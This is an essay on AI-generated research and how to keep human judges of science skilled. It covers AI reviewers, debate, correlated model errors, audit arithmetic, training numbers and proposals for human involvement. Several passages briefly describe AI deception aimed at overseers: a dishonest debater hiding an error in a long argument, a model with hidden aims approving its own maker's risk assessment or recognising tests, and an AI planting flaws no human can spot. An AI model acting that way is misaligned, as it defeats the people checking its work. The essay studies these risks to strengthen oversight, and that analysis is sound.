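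AI critics are useful because it's often easier to check a complaint than to think of it. A reviewer may never wonder whether the mice were running, but once an AI suggests it, she can ask for the data on their movement. If the AI finds nothing wrong, though, she can't tell whether the paper is sound or the AI missed a flaw without searching for flaws herself.

A critic can also work inside the research process. AUTO-PSYCH, a system built by Prystawski and colleagues, studies which sequences of coin flips look random to people. Most people think HTTHHHTH looks more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. A theorist agent proposes a theory of how people make this judgment and writes it as a program. A critic then generates artificial data from the program and looks for differences from real people's answers, and the theorist tries again. Without this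 inner loop, the system was noticeably worse at recovering a known theory. However, the comparison removed the whole loop, including the extra attempts at a theory, so the critic may not account for all of the difference.

AUTO-PSYCH's critic can compare each theory with people's actual answers, which gives it an advantage over a critic that reads a finished paper. In each of three runs with human participants, the system found a theory that fitted the answers better than the published theories did. But the winning theories looked different from one another while making similar predictions, so a good fit doesn't establish how people judge randomness. A psychologist would still have to think of an experiment that could distinguish between the theories, or at least recognise a good experiment if an agent proposed it.

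### Letting two AIs argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides who won. The three researchers hoped defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. If so, a judge who couldn't have answered the question could still reach the right verdict, because the debaters would narrow a large dispute to a point small enough to check.

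For example, one AI might argue that a new battery material conducts well, and the other might reply that the sample's shape distorted the measurement. The second AI might point to two samples of different thickness that gave different results. The judge then has to decide only whether the material should have given the same result at both thicknesses, instead of assessing the whole paper. She still needs to know some physics.

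Experiments in which people judge debates between AIs have gone fairly well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. They got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 roughly 10% more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. Debate helped sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong, less than it helped people with mainstream beliefs.

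Judging research is very different from these tests. In the story experiment, the debaters could quote the text and a computer verified the quotations, so the judges had solid evidence. A dispute over a research method may have no passage that settles it.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano described a more basic problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the mistake, even though everyone knows there must be one. If the honest debater can't say which of a thousand steps is wrong, the judge would struggle to tell the argument from a correct one of the same length. Research papers often contain long chains of reasoning, so this could be a serious problem for debates about them.

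### Does help from AI reduce the skill a judge needs?

AI would best make up for lost skill if it helped weak judges most. It may do so in one sense, since people with no access to the evidence gained a lot from debate. But a judge who knows less than the AI also has more trouble telling when to overrule it.

Emami and colleagues note that people and AI together rarely do better than the better of the two alone, citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In that analysis, the combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the trial in which doctors with GPT-4 diagnosed cases less accurately than GPT-4 did by itself. Most of the tasks in the meta-analysis were much simpler than reviewing a paper, but knowing when to trust an AI is probably no easier on a harder task.

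One of Emami and colleagues' case studies illustrates what an expert can contribute. A theorist had a minor result in computational complexity but had never found time to publish it, and asked Gemini 3 Pro to write it up. The AI planned the paper and expanded the proofs over eight rounds of instructions. The theorist noticed that it had left out relevant earlier work and corrected a false assumption in one of the lemmas, the smaller results that the main proof relies on. Emami and colleagues think that without an expert the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. Nobody tried it without an expert, but a non-expert would be likely to miss a false assumption in a fluent proof.

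Judges would need less skill if AI agents told them where to look. Emami and colleagues tested whether an agent would ask for help during ten research tasks. At first the agent had no way to ask. When they added one and encouraged the agent to use it, it asked a single question. Otherwise it made assumptions, even when it lacked something essential. When they required a question before every action, it asked 92, but only 4% of those were requests for a correction. The agent used GPT-5-mini, a small and now outdated model, and newer models may be better at recognizing when to ask. Even so, the experiment gives judges reason not to treat an agent's silence as a sign that everything went well.

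### Who checks the checker?

If an AI reviewer approves an AI's paper, somebody has to know whether the reviewer is any good. Having a second AI check the reviewer, and a third check the second, doesn't solve the problem if the only reason to trust each one is the next one's opinion.

The chain can end with a test rather than an opinion. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, and a laboratory can make the battery material and measure it. When neither is possible, people can give an AI reviewer papers with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds, much as the BMJ tested its human reviewers. They need to check only enough of its reports to know how often it makes mistakes.

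Planting errors is a good way to test reviewers on familiar kinds of mistake, but a reviewer that finds every missing control group may still miss a type of mistake that the test left out. If an AI plants the errors, it may choose ones that AI reviewers find easy to spot. A person who plants them needs to know how research in the field goes wrong in practice, and will need more skill as reviewers get better, because obvious errors will no longer test them.

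Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, already includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of risks from Anthropic's own models. Another reader is useful for a long, technical document, and if Claude finds a gap in the argument, people can check whether the gap is real. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, because a model with hidden aims might approve the assessment for reasons other than its quality. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

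Salatino and colleagues worry that if researchers lose the ability to find technical errors, they would have to rely on AI reviews and would then get even less practice. They deliberately exaggerate the risks in their article, and they offer no evidence that this has happened. But the Finnish accountants went through something similar on a small scale.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

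An honest, competent AI reviewer can still miss an error if it has learned the same false assumption as the AI that wrote the paper.

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 flaws and every AI reviewer misses 20 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both miss only about 4, because each misses a fifth of what the other missed. Now suppose all the reviewers miss the same 10 flaws, and each misses another 10 at random from the remaining 90. Each reviewer still misses 20, so you can't distinguish the two cases by testing one reviewer. But as more reviewers are added, the number of flaws they all miss approaches zero in the first case and never falls below 10 in the second.

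| Number of AI reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss, if their mistakes are independent | Flaws that all of them miss, if they share 10 blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Real models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. A journal that uses AI reviewers from three companies could therefore have much less protection than it thinks. These were mostly questions with set answers, though, so the 60% figure may not hold for research papers.

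Human reviewers also share mistakes. Shechtman's critics had all learned the same theory of crystals, so more of them would have made the same objection. But people can still add to AI reviews because their mistakes differ from the AI's. If every AI reviewer missed the same 10 of 100 flaws, a person who found just 3 of those 10 would add something that ten more AI reviewers couldn't, even if she missed most of the other 90.

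She can add this only if she isn't misled when the AI flags no problem, as the breast-screening readers were. An editor can reduce this risk by having her write down her verdict before she sees the AI's report, but she then has to fully review a paper that an AI has already reviewed.

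## How could one work out how much human research is enough?

People can't fully review everything AI produces, so a field has to decide how many results to check, how many people that takes, and how much research those people must do to stay good at checking. Economists have modelled how automation can erode expertise, but their models don't readily yield a number of people or hours. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, call their analysis purely theoretical. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, uses parameter values only to illustrate how the model behaves.

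One can still make a rough estimate from assumed numbers. It can show which numbers a field most needs to measure, though not how many scientists the field should employ.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose that a share f of the AI-written papers in a field are flawed, and that reviewers recognise a share s of the flawed ones. If they check a paper at random, the chance that it is flawed and they notice is f × s. If they check n papers this way, the chance that they find no flaws is (1 − f × s)ⁿ.

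Finding no flaws limits how common they could be, because that result would be very unlikely if flaws were common. If a fraction f of papers are flawed and reviewers catch each flawed paper with probability s, the chance that they find none in n papers is (1 − f × s)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f × s) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f × s is small, ln(1 − f × s) is about −f × s, so f is about 3/(n × s). Reviewers who find no flaws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true flaw rate is below 3/(n × s).

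| Reviewer sensitivity (s) | Upper limit on the flaw rate after 300 checks that find nothing | Checks needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 333 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 500 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1,500 |

The formula doesn't include the number of papers in the field, so auditing work doesn't have to grow with AI's output. People learn about as much from checking 300 papers out of a million as from checking 300 out of ten thousand. arXiv received 42,152 papers in October 2026, and 500 checks would cover just over 1% of them.

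But if 1% of those papers were flawed, that would still be about 420 that month, and the audit wouldn't show which ones. Anyone who wants to act on a particular paper still needs somebody to check it.

The formula also works only if reviewers can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment rejected 26% of the correct assertions. At that rate, reviewers of 300 sound papers would raise 78 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. If one alarm turned out to be a real flaw, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, which would raise the limit at s = 0.6 from 1.7% to 2.6%.

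In laboratory science, even 300 checks may be too many. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical tests to stay expensive while ideas become almost free. If each check takes one person a month in the lab, 300 checks take 25 person-years. Laboratory fields may have to accept a much looser limit, or audit only the parts of a paper that people can check at a desk.

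### Finding out how good the reviewers are

An audit may find no errors because the papers are good or because the reviewers missed the errors. To tell which, the field has to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch (s) by giving them papers with planted errors, as the BMJ did.

Estimating s takes a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the best estimate of s is 0.6, but anything from about 0.46 to 0.72 is plausible. A cautious auditor would use the low end, which raises the limit after 300 checks from 1.7% to 2.2%. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to find as real ones, because if they are easier, the reviewers will look better than they are.

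Random checks are nearly useless against rare disasters. Suppose one AI safety paper in 10,000 recommends a training method that would make models dangerous. A random audit of 300 papers has only a 3% chance of including one. To show at s = 0.6 that such papers are rarer than one in 10,000, reviewers would have to check 50,000 papers and find none. It makes more sense to check every result that a company is about to apply to a powerful model, since there are far fewer of those.

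Random checks also miss flaws that no human would recognise. For these, s is zero, so the formula gives no limit, however many papers people check. Planted errors can't reveal the problem, because whoever plants them has to know about them. An AI system trying to mislead its reviewers would look for flaws of this kind.

Human reviewers can also share blind spots, as AI reviewers do. Suppose 5% of papers use a faulty piece of software, and a reviewer checking one of those papers has a 60% chance of spotting the fault. If the checks were independent, the chance of missing the fault in all 300 checks would be about one in 10,000. But if the reviewers all learned the field from the same people, either all of them or none of them may know about the fault. The chance of missing it everywhere is then 40%, and more checks by the same reviewers won't help. This is a good reason to have more reviewers,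 from more varied backgrounds, than the number of checks alone would require.

### How many people must be in training

Suppose a specialty needs N judges, each of whom works for L years after training. It has to replace N/L of them a year. If a share c of the people who start training become judges, it needs N/(L × c) people to start training each year.

If there are 30 judges with 30-year careers, one retires each year. If half of trainees finish, two people have to start training each year to replace that judge. If training takes eight years, at most 16 people are in training at once. The real number would be lower, because people who drop out usually leave before the eighth year. If every dropout left after two years, there would be about ten.

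The completion rate, c, is the share of students who finish a doctorate and become judges of research in their field. It excludes someone who earns a doctorate in neuroscience and goes to work for a bank, so c could be far below a half.

Very small specialties are also fragile. A specialty with five judges would need a new entrant only every three years. There is a one-in-eight chance that three entrants in a row would drop out, in which case about nine years of recruiting would produce no new judges.

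The total for science depends on the number of specialties. With 1,000 specialties, the same assumptions give 30,000 judges, 2,000 entrants a year and at most 16,000 people in training. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one affects these numbers.

| Assumption changed | Low and high values | Entrants a year | Most people in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of specialties | 300 to 10,000 | 600 to 20,000 | 4,800 to 160,000 |
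| Judges in each specialty | 10 to 100 | About 670 to 6,700 | About 5,300 to 53,000 |
| Completion rate | 0.8 to 0.1 | 1,250 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 80,000 |
| Years of training | 5 to 12 | 2,000 | 10,000 to 24,000 |
| Career length in years | 40 to 20 | 1,500 to 3,000 | 12,000 to 24,000 |

The number of specialties matters most to the estimate, mainly because it's unclear where one specialty ends and another begins. In the test of Harry Collins's knowledge of gravitational waves, physicists from other specialties could barely tell good answers from bad ones, which suggests that specialties are narrow and very numerous. But people with interactional expertise can judge work in neighbouring specialties if they stay in touch with those who do it, so not every specialty would need 30 practising judges of its own.

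For comparison, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, counted about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2019 and May 2026, or roughly 30,000 a year. With 1,000 specialties, the world would need 1,000 new judges a year, about 3% of the annual US total. With 10,000 specialties and a completion rate of 0.1, it would need 100,000 people to start training every year, more than three times that total. Depending on the assumptions, then, either most scientists could safely stop doing research or there are already too few of them.

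### How much time each judge needs for research

Judges have to keep up their skill after training. Suppose a judge in full practice recognises 90% of flawed papers, one who gave up research long ago recognises 20%, and a judge who stops doing research loses a tenth of the remaining gap between their current rate and 20% each year. That judge would recognise 61% of flawed papers after five years and 44% after ten. If the judge checks 300 papers and finds no flaws, the upper limit on the share of papers that are flawed is 1.1% in full practice, 1.6% after five years without research and 2.3% after ten, although the papers haven't changed.

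Suppose the judge spends a share p of the year on research without AI, and that this restores lost skill in proportion to the time spent, with a full year restoring all of it. If K is the share of the losable skill that the judge still has, the judge regains p × (1 − K) each year and loses 0.1 × K. These balance when K = p/(p + 0.1). A judge who spends a fifth of the year on research settles at K = 2/3, which makes s equal to 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.67.

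Research takes time away from checking, though. Suppose a team that did no research of its own could check 300 papers a year. If its members spent a fifth of their time on research, they could check only 240.

| Share of time on unaided research | Papers checked | s if judges lose 10% a year | Upper limit on flaw rate | s if judges lose 50% a year | Upper limit on flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
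| None | 300 | 0.20 | 5.0% | 0.20 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 285 | 0.43 | 2.4% | 0.26 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 270 | 0.55 | 2.0% | 0.32 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 240 | 0.67 | 1.9% | 0.40 | 3.1% |
| 40% | 180 | 0.76 | 2.2% | 0.51 | 3.3% |

If skill fades slowly, about one day of research a month halves the limit compared with doing none. When judges spend more than about a fifth of their time on research, their judgment still improves, but the audit gets worse because they check so few papers. Any share between 10% and 40% gives nearly the same result. The rate of skill loss matters much more, and nobody has measured it for research judgment. Even a loss of 50% a year would be slower than that of the hand skills in the 2025 meta-analysis, which faded by half in little more than six months, though mostly in people who had only recently learned them.

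The table depends heavily on the assumption that even a little practice helps. If a day a month is too little to maintain any skill, as could well be true of designing experiments, judges would do better to stop checking for a whole year every five years and do research instead. If checking papers without AI and later learning what was wrong with them is good practice, judges may need to do hardly any other research.

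If each of 1,000 specialties had 30 judges who spent a fifth of their time on research, that would equal 6,000 people doing research full time. At most 16,000 more would be in training. On these assumptions, people would do most of the necessary research while learning to judge, and the rest to stay competent afterwards.

### Why people might not do enough

This arithmetic shows how much practice a field needs, but not whether anyone has a reason to do it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the term "Missing Junior Loop" for what happens when companies automate the routine work through which juniors learn.

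In the model by Catalini and colleagues, expertise grows each year by an amount proportional to study^γ × practice^(1−γ), while a fixed share of existing expertise fades. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a field depends on theory. Suppose AI takes over three quarters of the practice and people study as much as before. Expertise eventually falls by half if γ is 0.5, but by only 13% if γ is 0.9. Catalini and colleagues suggest that theoretical physics has a high γ and entrepreneurship a low one. Practice in simulations can replace some of the lost work, but with no practice of any kind, expertise falls to zero however much people study.

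In the model, the cost of checking AI's work is also given by a formula: the expert's pay times the delay before the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. An error in code may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show up. An expert with twice the experience can check faster, but if that expert is paid three times as much, each check costs 50% more, which gives companies a reason to use the work unchecked.

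Catalini and colleagues count AI work that people can't affordably verify as waste or risk. That seems too pessimistic for research, because a random audit can put a limit on how much is wrong with the papers nobody has checked. Their view does fit cases where auditing fails, such as rare disasters.

Acemoglu and colleagues focus more on what individuals learn for their own purposes. A doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about the patient. Working on a case teaches the doctor about both, but the doctor does it mainly for the patient. What the doctor learns about the disease also helps other doctors, and nobody pays for that. If AI gives excellent advice about each patient, doctors do less of this work, and everyone ends up with less general knowledge.

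General knowledge also goes out of date in this model, so each generation has to learn a certain amount just to maintain it. Suppose the stock of general knowledge is 4 and this generation adds 1, making 5. The model treats uncertainty as 1 divided by the stock, so uncertainty is now 0.20. As the world changes, uncertainty rises by a fixed amount, say 0.05, to 0.25, which brings the stock back to 4. If the generation adds only 0.5, the stock ends up at about 3.7. The next generation then has even less reason to learn, because specific knowledge is worth less to someone who lacks general knowledge.

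Whether this decline stops depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by over 4%, general knowledge can fall to zero and stay there, and accurate enough AI makes this inevitable. If people respond less strongly, general knowledge still falls as AI advice improves, but it settles above zero. Rules that require a minimum number of years of training make people respond less, which is one argument for keeping such rules in medicine.

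*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes two reasonable criticisms of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. The main result depends on how strongly people respond, which nobody has measured, and the model assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption looks particularly weak in mathematics, where AI has already resolved long-standing conjectures. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI makes discoveries that add to the stock of general knowledge. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. A proof that people can use but not follow might add to the stock in this sense without making anyone better at judging the next proof.

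In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations don't overlap, and argues that including older people would change its results about stability. This matters for science because students learn a great deal from their supervisors.

Ide's model centers on such teaching. People are novices for one period and experts for the next, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. The best experts take on several novices, so their methods spread. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the other novices work for less skilled experts. Novices then learn less on average, even though their number doesn't fall.

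In Ide's illustrative example, automation raises output by about 68% at first. But growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period, and by the third period output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. The opposite happens if AI saves the best experts enough time to take on more novices.

Real students don't acquire all of their supervisor's skill, and the size of the effect in the example depends on numbers nobody has measured. But the model shows how a specialty could have its 16 trainees and still lose skill if they learn from its weaker judges, which a headcount would miss. With 30 judges and at most 16 trainees, only about half of the judges need to take a trainee, so the specialty could place every newcomer with one of its better judges.

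### What trainees already hand over

Gross and colleagues ran the abstracts of those 226,000 graduates' dissertations through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They also checked a random sample of whole dissertations to confirm that an AI-written abstract usually means the rest contains AI writing too. They found AI writing in 29% of the dissertations from 2026, but fewer than 5% of that year's dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

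The share rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025, according to a Chinese news report on the study (李, 2026, *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*). In mathematics and computer science, the fields with the highest use, it was 36%. The detector found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023, when hardly anyone had a chatbot that could write one, so false alarms probably don't explain much of the rise.

A student who spends five years on experiments and then has AI write the abstract has still done the research. Gross and colleagues argue that writing is nevertheless an important part of training, because scientists often find holes in their reasoning when they have to state it precisely. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how well anyone reasons. AI writing was also more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, some of whom may have used it mainly to fix their English.

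A small survey suggests that students hand over other work too. In *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), 79 of 83 respondents had used AI for their thesis. Of those 79, 62% had used it to develop research questions or claims, 61% for data analysis and 73% when they were stuck. Only about a third described it as a tool that wrote for them. The respondents were on professional courses, so doctoral students may behave differently. Still, choosing a question and getting unstuck are closer than polishing an abstract to what a judge of research needs to learn.

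Junior research jobs haven't disappeared, at least in economics. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) is based on an AI reading of the acknowledgments in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share that thanked a human research assistant fell only from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. Authors may have changed whom they thank, and papers come out long after the work is done, so the effects of the newest AI tools may not be visible yet. In the bureau's series on statistical methods, only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant, but Wallsten found that series by searching all the bureau's series for unusual cases.

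Gross and colleagues also followed graduates into their jobs. Compared with others from the same programme and year, those with AI-written abstracts were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Among people who had been undergraduates in the United States, the reported difference for academia was 17%. AI may not be the cause, since students who already plan to leave academia have less reason to care about their dissertation.

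Even if AI were the cause, the effect on the supply of judges would be small. If 29% of students became 17% less likely to stay, the completion rate would fall by about 5%, from 0.5 to 0.475. A specialty with 30 judges would then need 2.1 entrants a year instead of 2.

A loss of skill among those who stay would matter far more. If people who trained with AI had a sensitivity of only 0.6, compared with 0.9 for their predecessors, a field would need 50% more checks to get the same assurance. If they all missed the same flaws, recruiting more people with the same training wouldn't make up the difference. The dissertation study can't show whether this is happening. A field could find out fairly cheaply by asking people who finished their doctorates in 2019 and people who finished in 2026 to find planted errors in the same papers without AI. It could then retest the second group once they have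 as much experience as the first group had at the first test.

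## What would keep human experts involved on purpose?

If a test with planted errors showed that recently trained scientists were worse at judging research than their predecessors, their field would have to decide what work people must keep doing themselves. Several groups have already proposed measures, including reserving certain decisions for authors and reviewers, having students practise without AI, and designing software that leaves part of the work to its user. Hardly anyone has tested whether these measures keep people good at judging research.

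### A test for handing over a task

Heidari and Mohseni published the most detailed proposal in October 2026. Advice about which tasks people should keep often depends on what AI does badly, so it goes out of date as models improve. Heidari and Mohseni instead assume that AI already does the core tasks of science better than people do, but they still want researchers to delegate a task only if two conditions hold.

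They name two conditions. The first, human understanding, requires that the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and that it keeps the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Whether a task can be handed to AI depends on the field. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, software can find and screen the papers because researchers gain their understanding mainly from putting the findings together. But an anthropologist who sends an AI to talk to villagers changes the research itself, because the relationship with the villagers is the method.

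The understanding condition applies to a whole community, so one person can't easily use it. A field loses almost nothing if one student has an agent write her simulation, but if every student does, eventually nobody will be able to check a simulation. Heidari and Mohseni's default rules for each phase of research help here, because a field can adapt them and then apply them to everyone.

| Phase | What AI may do | What researchers keep | What beginners do without AI |
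|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named person chooses, gives reasons and can reject the AI's suggestions | Choose questions and read the main literature |
| Choosing a method | Suggest methods and criticise the researchers' choice | Enough understanding to judge whether the method fits | Search for a method themselves first |
| Doing the work | Varies by field | The parts that produce understanding | Carry out the method |
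| Checking their own results | Rerun analyses, find errors and fix them | An understanding of any fix that affects the results | Find and fix their own errors |
| Interpreting the results | Offer other readings | The final judgment, which a named author answers for | Interpret the results |
| Writing | Polish and expand an argument the authors have worked out | The ability to defend every claim | Develop and write down their own argument |
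| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A reviewer known to the editor evaluates the main argument | No separate rule |
| After publication | Replicate the work | Criticism of the paper | Repeat some published work by hand, as training |

Beginners would work this way until senior researchers judged them competent, and could then hand more of the work to agents. Scientists already usually do less hands-on work as their careers progress. But a professor who leaves the experiments to her students still spends her days with people who do them. The case of Harry Collins suggests that such contact keeps a person's judgment up to date, and she would lose that contact if she left the experiments to agents.

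The community as a whole has to keep its skills, but the phase rules don't require any established researcher to go back and practise. Someone who qualified in 2030 could leave every analysis to AI for fifteen years and still review papers, as long as they could explain their recommendations.

### Examining people instead of policing AI

Many of these rules would be impossible to enforce directly. Nobody can see whether a researcher interpreted her results before asking an AI about them, or whether she chose a hypothesis that the AI had ranked first. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) similarly concedes that a ban on AI-written reviews may be unenforceable because they are hard to detect reliably.

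Heidari and Mohseni therefore care less about whether someone used AI than about whether they can explain and defend the work without it. They want doctoral students to justify their methods aloud, analyse data live in an examination and criticise work they haven't seen before. They would apply rules about AI use mainly in courses, exams and supervised training, where somebody can watch.

Their own paper illustrates the problem. Heidari discloses that she wrote the thesis, the recommendations and the first draft without AI. She adapted the wording of the two-part test, with minor changes, from Claude's suggestions, and Claude drafted several later passages from points she supplied, according to the same disclosure. A reader can't check any of this from the text. But her colleagues could question her about the argument when she presented it at a lunch seminar, and their objections led her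 to add a section.

Live examinations would also help with hiring. *The Industrialization of Research* asks how to evaluate a young scientist who trained in an AI-driven laboratory, and notes that someone who excels at directing AI may be lost without it. A university could give each applicant for a neuroscience job a dataset, a paper based on it and an afternoon without AI. A good applicant should notice if the paper attributes brain activity in mice to a flashing screen when the data show that the mice were running.

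Some of the other checks are much weaker. Heidari and Mohseni also count on replies to reviewers to show whether authors understand their work, but an AI can write those replies. A job talk with unexpected questions is better evidence.

Examiners would have to vary the problems, or they would repeat the airlines' mistake of rehearsing the same few failures. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, suggest some useful tasks for both people and machines. In one, the problem reads as though it has an answer but lacks the information needed to solve it, and the examiner scores whether the person notices. In another, the person gets new information halfway through and has to decide whether to change approach. They also propose bringing people back weeks or months later to see what they carry over to a related problem.

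These are sensible ways to measure unaided ability, but nobody has shown that people who pass such an exam go on to judge research well. An exam taken once, at 28, also can't measure what a scientist can still do at 50.

### "Verified" and "understood"

AI may produce correct results faster than people can make sense of them, so Heidari and Mohseni want papers to say which results humans understand. A finding is "verified" if someone has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as replication or a proof checker. A verified finding is also "understood" if members of the community can explain, defend and contest it.

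Researchers who reported a result found by AI would state whether any human could explain why it holds. Researchers who relied on a result nobody understood would disclose that. Funders would pay people to explain such results, starting with those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse and those on which many other findings depend.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how this might work. It easily meets the direction condition, because mathematicians decided long ago that the question mattered and a named person, Levent Alpöge, chose the general approach. It is also verified, since several independent checkers accepted the Lean code.

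But mathematicians don't yet understand the proof, so the right label for now is "verified". Heidari and Mohseni expect a community that understands a proof to be able to describe its strategy, reproduce the argument without the code, and adapt its methods to a new problem. In late November experts could only describe the strategy.

Mathematicians could still use the theorem. They have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and they could now drop the "if". Under the proposal, they would add that these results depend on a proof nobody yet understands. Explaining the proof would also be a high priority because so much depends on it, even though there is no real danger that the theorem is false.

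It's less clear whether the test allowed Alpöge to hand over so much of the search. Before the proof existed, nobody could have known whether people would be able to follow it. Heidari and Mohseni allow research that deliberately skips the work of understanding, but only in emergencies and only after a democratic decision by the people affected. Work on a conjecture from 1859 doesn't meet the first condition. In mathematics, at least, the test seems more useful for deciding what to do with a result than for deciding whether to let an AI look for it.

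The labels are also too coarse. Terence Tao, for example, can explain only part of why the Jacobian counterexample works. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, yet under their rule this result would have to be labelled either understood or not. The rule also counts a result as understood if "any human" can explain it, so one expert would be enough. The classification of finite simple groups shows how risky it is to depend on a few experts who are close to retirement.

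The labels would give mathematicians a reason to practise explaining proofs. They are also easier to enforce than rules about AI use, because anyone who doubts that a result is understood can ask its authors to explain it. But the labels wouldn't necessarily help anyone stay good at finding proofs or at spotting errors in laboratory work.

### Who answers for the paper?

Mathematicians had begun to agree on rules before the autumn's results. Alper, Barany and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June. It followed a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

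Under the declaration, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of work they publish, even if a machine found the argument. The declaration recommends that mathematical societies hold such work to high standards, which might include a human description of the central argument. It also supports public laboratories for automated mathematics that don't depend on industry for money or management.

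Having humans write the description would exercise their skill at explaining. A journal can easily check that a paper has a description, but not that a human wrote it or that it matches the formal proof. A rule for journals also doesn't apply to a company that publishes its proof somewhere else. Alpöge's proof came out as code, with no paper and so no description. The declaration asks industry to follow the same standards as mathematicians, but acknowledges that mathematicians have little say in what companies do.

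Alper and colleagues say surprisingly little about how mathematicians would stay competent. They warn that automation could permanently destroy some of the field's understanding, and that students and young mathematicians often suffer most. They also note that mathematicians' judgment often develops through research they direct themselves. But they don't recommend what students should prove unaided or how experienced mathematicians should keep in practice. Their closest advice is to stay informed about new tools.

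Being responsible for a paper doesn't by itself give a scientist practice in research. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes a hypothetical scientist who assigns a project to an AI agent. Two weeks later, the agent has directed the experiments, hired a few humans for jobs the robots couldn't do, analysed the data and drafted the paper. The scientist reads the draft, revises it and approves it for submission, and can accept full responsibility for every word without having done any of the research.

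In *AI and authorship*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, Branas and Levine (2026) would forbid authors from delegating certain tasks to AI, including having the initial idea, defining the research question, assessing the quality of the data and drawing the final conclusions. They would allow AI to search the literature, generate hypotheses, help select methods, write code and analyse data, and would require authors to disclose any generative AI they use.

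The two lists are hard to separate. Suppose an AI reads everything about vision in mice and reports that nobody has tested how the neurons respond when the mice can't run. It has found a gap in the literature, which AI may do. It then suggests what such an experiment would find, which is generating a hypothesis, and AI may do that too. By then, little of the "initial idea" is left for the scientist to think of, and nobody else could tell whether the scientist or the AI had it first.

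The lists also reserve the wrong tasks for people if the aim is to keep them skilled. People learn how an analysis can go wrong by choosing methods, cleaning data and fixing code, and authors may give all of that work to AI. They would still have to identify every limitation of the study, but with much less experience.

Branas and Levine want questions to come from people partly because they expect AI to recycle old ideas. Bisht and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked 12 AI models to propose new hypotheses based on 102 published papers, then estimated how many distinct ideas the hypotheses contained, counting near-duplicates for less. For the papers on materials, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each raised this only to 3.6. For comparison, ten hypotheses about ten different papers amounted to 6.5.

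So a laboratory that consults ten AI systems may get little more variety than by asking one system ten times. But the experiment didn't include people, and ten battery chemists who read the same paper might also give similar suggestions.

Many scientists already ask AI for ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the academics often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. For more specific research questions, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. On average, they followed up on about a third of its answers, for example by asking it to check or revise something. They could have checked the rest outside the chat. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People who sign up for its academic plan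 also probably use AI more than most.

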